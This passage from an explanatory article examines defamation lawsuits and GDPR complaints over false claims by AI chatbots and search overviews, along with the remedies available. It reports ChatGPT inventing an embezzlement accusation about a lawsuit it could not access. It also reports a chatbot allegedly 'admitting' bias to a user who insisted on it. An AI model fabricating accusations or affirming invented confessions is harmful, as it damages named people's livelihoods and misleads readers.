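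A regional court in Munich did make a finding about the cause of a mistake, in a case about companies rather than people. When users searched for a German publisher or its subsidiary together with the word "scam", which Google's own autocomplete had suggested, an AI Overview described the company as known for dubious practices. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the court found nobody had accused the publishers of such misconduct, and that the system had confused them with other companies under suspicion. A query like that probably brings up pages about fraud whether or not they concern the right company, and it also implies which answer the user expects.

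### A claim with no source

The evidence for fabrication is strongest in Walters v. OpenAI, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first lawsuit to allege defamation by a chatbot. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

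ChatGPT could not have read the lawsuit. AEI quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open his link and had no information about the period in which the suit was filed. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* adds that the model's data ended before the filing date. These limits were a reason to abstain, but ChatGPT answered anyway. Repetition might still explain why it chose Walters's name, since he was a spokesman for the foundation and many pages probably mention them together. But it could have produced the accusation even if no page had accused him of anything.

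### Cases where the cause is unknown

The other lawsuits provide much less information about where the claims came from. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the complaint alleges that customers cancelled contracts after finding the claim through Google. This is evidence of harm, but it doesn't show whether the system invented the lawsuit, confused two companies or copied a mistaken page.

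Lawsuits by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, may show the effect of a repeated false claim. The judge's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck alleges are false and that Google does not defend as true. Four of them, from August 2025, place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta's chatbot had already made the same false claim, and Starbuck had sued Meta over it in April 2025.

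News coverage of the Meta lawsuit may have put Starbuck's name and the riot on many pages, which Google's systems then retrieved or learned from. Alternatively, both companies' models may have independently linked a conservative activist to the event. Neither explanation has been tested, and the remaining statements differ more from one another. Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI invented sources for its claims, which would suggest fabrication. The false statements in a single lawsuit may therefore have different causes.

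Starbuck's own explanation comes from the chatbot. He alleges that it admitted to a deliberate bias against him and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams declined to dismiss these allegations before the parties had exchanged evidence, since at that stage she had to assume in Starbuck's favour that they might be true. The alleged admissions are very weak technical evidence, because a model normally has no access to usage records and may agree with a user who insists that it is biased.

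### What courts have decided

| Case | Latest known step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | Judgment for OpenAI | 19 May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | Settlement, amount undisclosed | August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | Federal judge returned the case to state court | 9 January 2026 |
| German publishers v. Google (Munich) | Temporary injunction against Google, which said it would appeal | Appeal announced 12 June 2026 |
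| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Judge refused to dismiss the case | 24 July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google (federal court, Illinois) | Judge let part of the case proceed; Keene then amended his complaint | September and 14 October 2026 |

None of the five disputes that 報新聞 checked had led to an award of damages. Hood never sued and had dropped the idea by February 2024, mainly because of the cost. Under his settlement with Meta, Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias and fabricated answers, but the settlement set no legal precedent.

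Walters lost on three grounds. First, the court held that the answer had not communicated a defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, had seen repeated warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports, he had not established the damages that his claim required. According to Goldman, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

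The first ground depends heavily on the reader. A client who looks up Ellison before hiring her may know nothing about fabricated answers and may have no way to check. Goldman observes that if general warnings always defeated a claim, no one could sue successfully. Google made such an argument in Keene's case in January, telling the court that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The judge found a dispute over whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Adams also left the question of disclaimers for later, and noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

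In the Wolf River case, the judge held that Google had asked too late to have the case heard in federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. The decision did not address whether the overview was defamatory. Wolf River had sent Google the complaint in March 2025 with a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages for the previous year, an amount that no court has assessed.

The Munich court went furthest against a company. Under German case law, a search engine that lists other people's pages is liable only if someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it fails to act. Google argued that this protection covered its overviews. UTS (2026) reports that the court disagreed because the overviews are new content created by the search engine's operator. According to Security Management, the court also held that statements generated by an algorithm have no free speech protection.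 Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google will appeal, so the ruling may be overturned.

### Fault and the effect of a warning

In American defamation law, a person suing over a false and damaging statement must usually also show that the publisher was at fault. A private person such as Ellison would generally have to show at least negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure must show actual malice, which means that the publisher, with or without spite, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

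Both standards are hard to apply to a chat model because nobody at the company reads its answers before the user does. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it made false statements. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this particular answer was likely to be false.

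A warning can give the company that knowledge. Once Ellison has told the company that its product falsely calls her a fraudster, the company knows about a specific claim and can look into it. If the product continues to make the claim, she can argue that the company published something it knew to be false. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) makes this point about Starbuck's case and adds that the company, not the AI, must have the knowledge.

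The order of events therefore matters. Starbuck alleges that he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit date from 14 August 2025 or later. Keene alleges that he complained in May 2025 about the false claim of a life sentence, and that the claim appeared again in an overview on 15 June 2026. In his amended complaint, he alleges that Google failed to correct its errors for seventeen months. If that is accurate, his argument is much stronger than Walters's was, though he still has to prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure.

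A letter to the company is not enough, because the plaintiff must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication had the required knowledge. That is difficult when hundreds of people build and run a product. Adams did not rule out that Google's legal department shared this responsibility. She had not seen Starbuck's letters, so she did not know whether they identified the statements he later sued over.

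That gap matters more for some causes than for others. A model tends to repeat a learned falsehood in much the same form, so a letter describing it gives the company fair warning of the next occurrence. Fabrications can change each time, so a company that has blocked one invented crime may not have known about the next, although a long series of them would at least show that its product was unreliable about this person.

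Random sampling also makes false accusations harder to reproduce. If a model accuses Ellison in 5% of its answers, an employee who asks the question 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing no accusation ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). The company could then honestly report that it found no problem. A complaint should therefore include the exact question, the date, the product and a screenshot, and the company should check many answers to several wordings of the question.

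### The European duty of accuracy

In the European Union, people can ask for a correction without proving negligence or malice. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Someone whose request fails can complain to a national data protection authority.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI based on this duty. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it, which would also have hidden other information about the person. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted murderer, mixing the invented crime with real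 details about his family and home town.

By the time noyb filed the second complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web to answer such questions and no longer made the claim about the Norwegian man. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. The first complaint was still undecided at the time of the second, and neither complaint is a finding against OpenAI.

These complaints raise the question of how a company can correct false information in a model. It can change a date in a customer record, but a model has no single entry for Ellison's criminal record. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If a model is not anonymous, the duty of accuracy could apply to its weights as well as to the answers users see.

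### What each remedy can reach

A person who finds a false claim can ask the AI company to correct it. According to 報新聞, people can ask OpenAI to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, even if they don't have an account. They explain what is wrong and provide proof of identity. OpenAI reviews each request and may refuse it. Google lets users report a problem below an AI Overview, and Gemini has a menu option for legal complaints. A click on a feedback button leaves little evidence of what the company learned, so someone who may later need to prove that the company was notified would be wise to send a dated letter too.

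A successful request can lead to quite different measures, and their effects depend on where the claim is:

| Measure | Claim learned in training | Claim in a conversation or saved memory | Claim on a retrieved page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks answers containing the name | Hides it | Hides it | Hides it |
| Correcting or removing the page | No effect on the existing model | No effect | Works once the search index is up to date |
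| Deleting the conversation or memory entry | No effect | Removes it for that user | No effect |
| Retraining or editing the model | May remove it | Little effect | Little effect |

Filters are the only measure here that developers can use without knowing why a model makes a false claim. According to a newspaper report cited by 報新聞, after Hood complained, OpenAI changed how a newer version of ChatGPT described him, while the older version showed an error message when users asked about him. An error message blocks the accusation, but it also stops the model from explaining that Hood exposed the scandal. It would also affect anyone else with the same name. A filter can also miss an answer that refers to Ellison only as the accountant at a particular firm.

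**Source removal** is the obvious choice when a chatbot has copied a page, as in Germain's test. Ellison would need to find the original and its copies, and ask each site to correct or delete its version. A correction may be better than deletion if it clearly states that she has no conviction, because a search system can then retrieve accurate information. OpenAI's removal procedure, by contrast, changes only ChatGPT's answers, so other companies' search tools and developers collecting training text can still access the pages.

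If the model did confuse Hood's role, removing the articles about him would have been the wrong remedy, because they were accurate and are the evidence that he did nothing wrong. Removing pages could not have helped Walters, because there was no page to remove.

Retraining is the only measure in the table that can change what the model has learned, but a private person can rarely force a company to do it. Even a willing company has to make sure the correction lasts, because later training can undo edits and restore unlearned facts. An injunction such as the one in Munich orders the company to stop making the statement but lets it choose how, and it will probably use a filter because that is cheaper and faster.

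None of these measures reaches people who have already read the claim. In another lawsuit against Google, quoted in *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, a man alleges that a local woman read false sex-crime accusations about him, stopped her children from cleaning his house and spread the accusations around town before he could respond. His allegations remain unproven. If one of Ellison's clients told ten others what a chatbot had written, Ellison would have to find and persuade each of them herself. The record of the chatbot's answer might be her best evidence.
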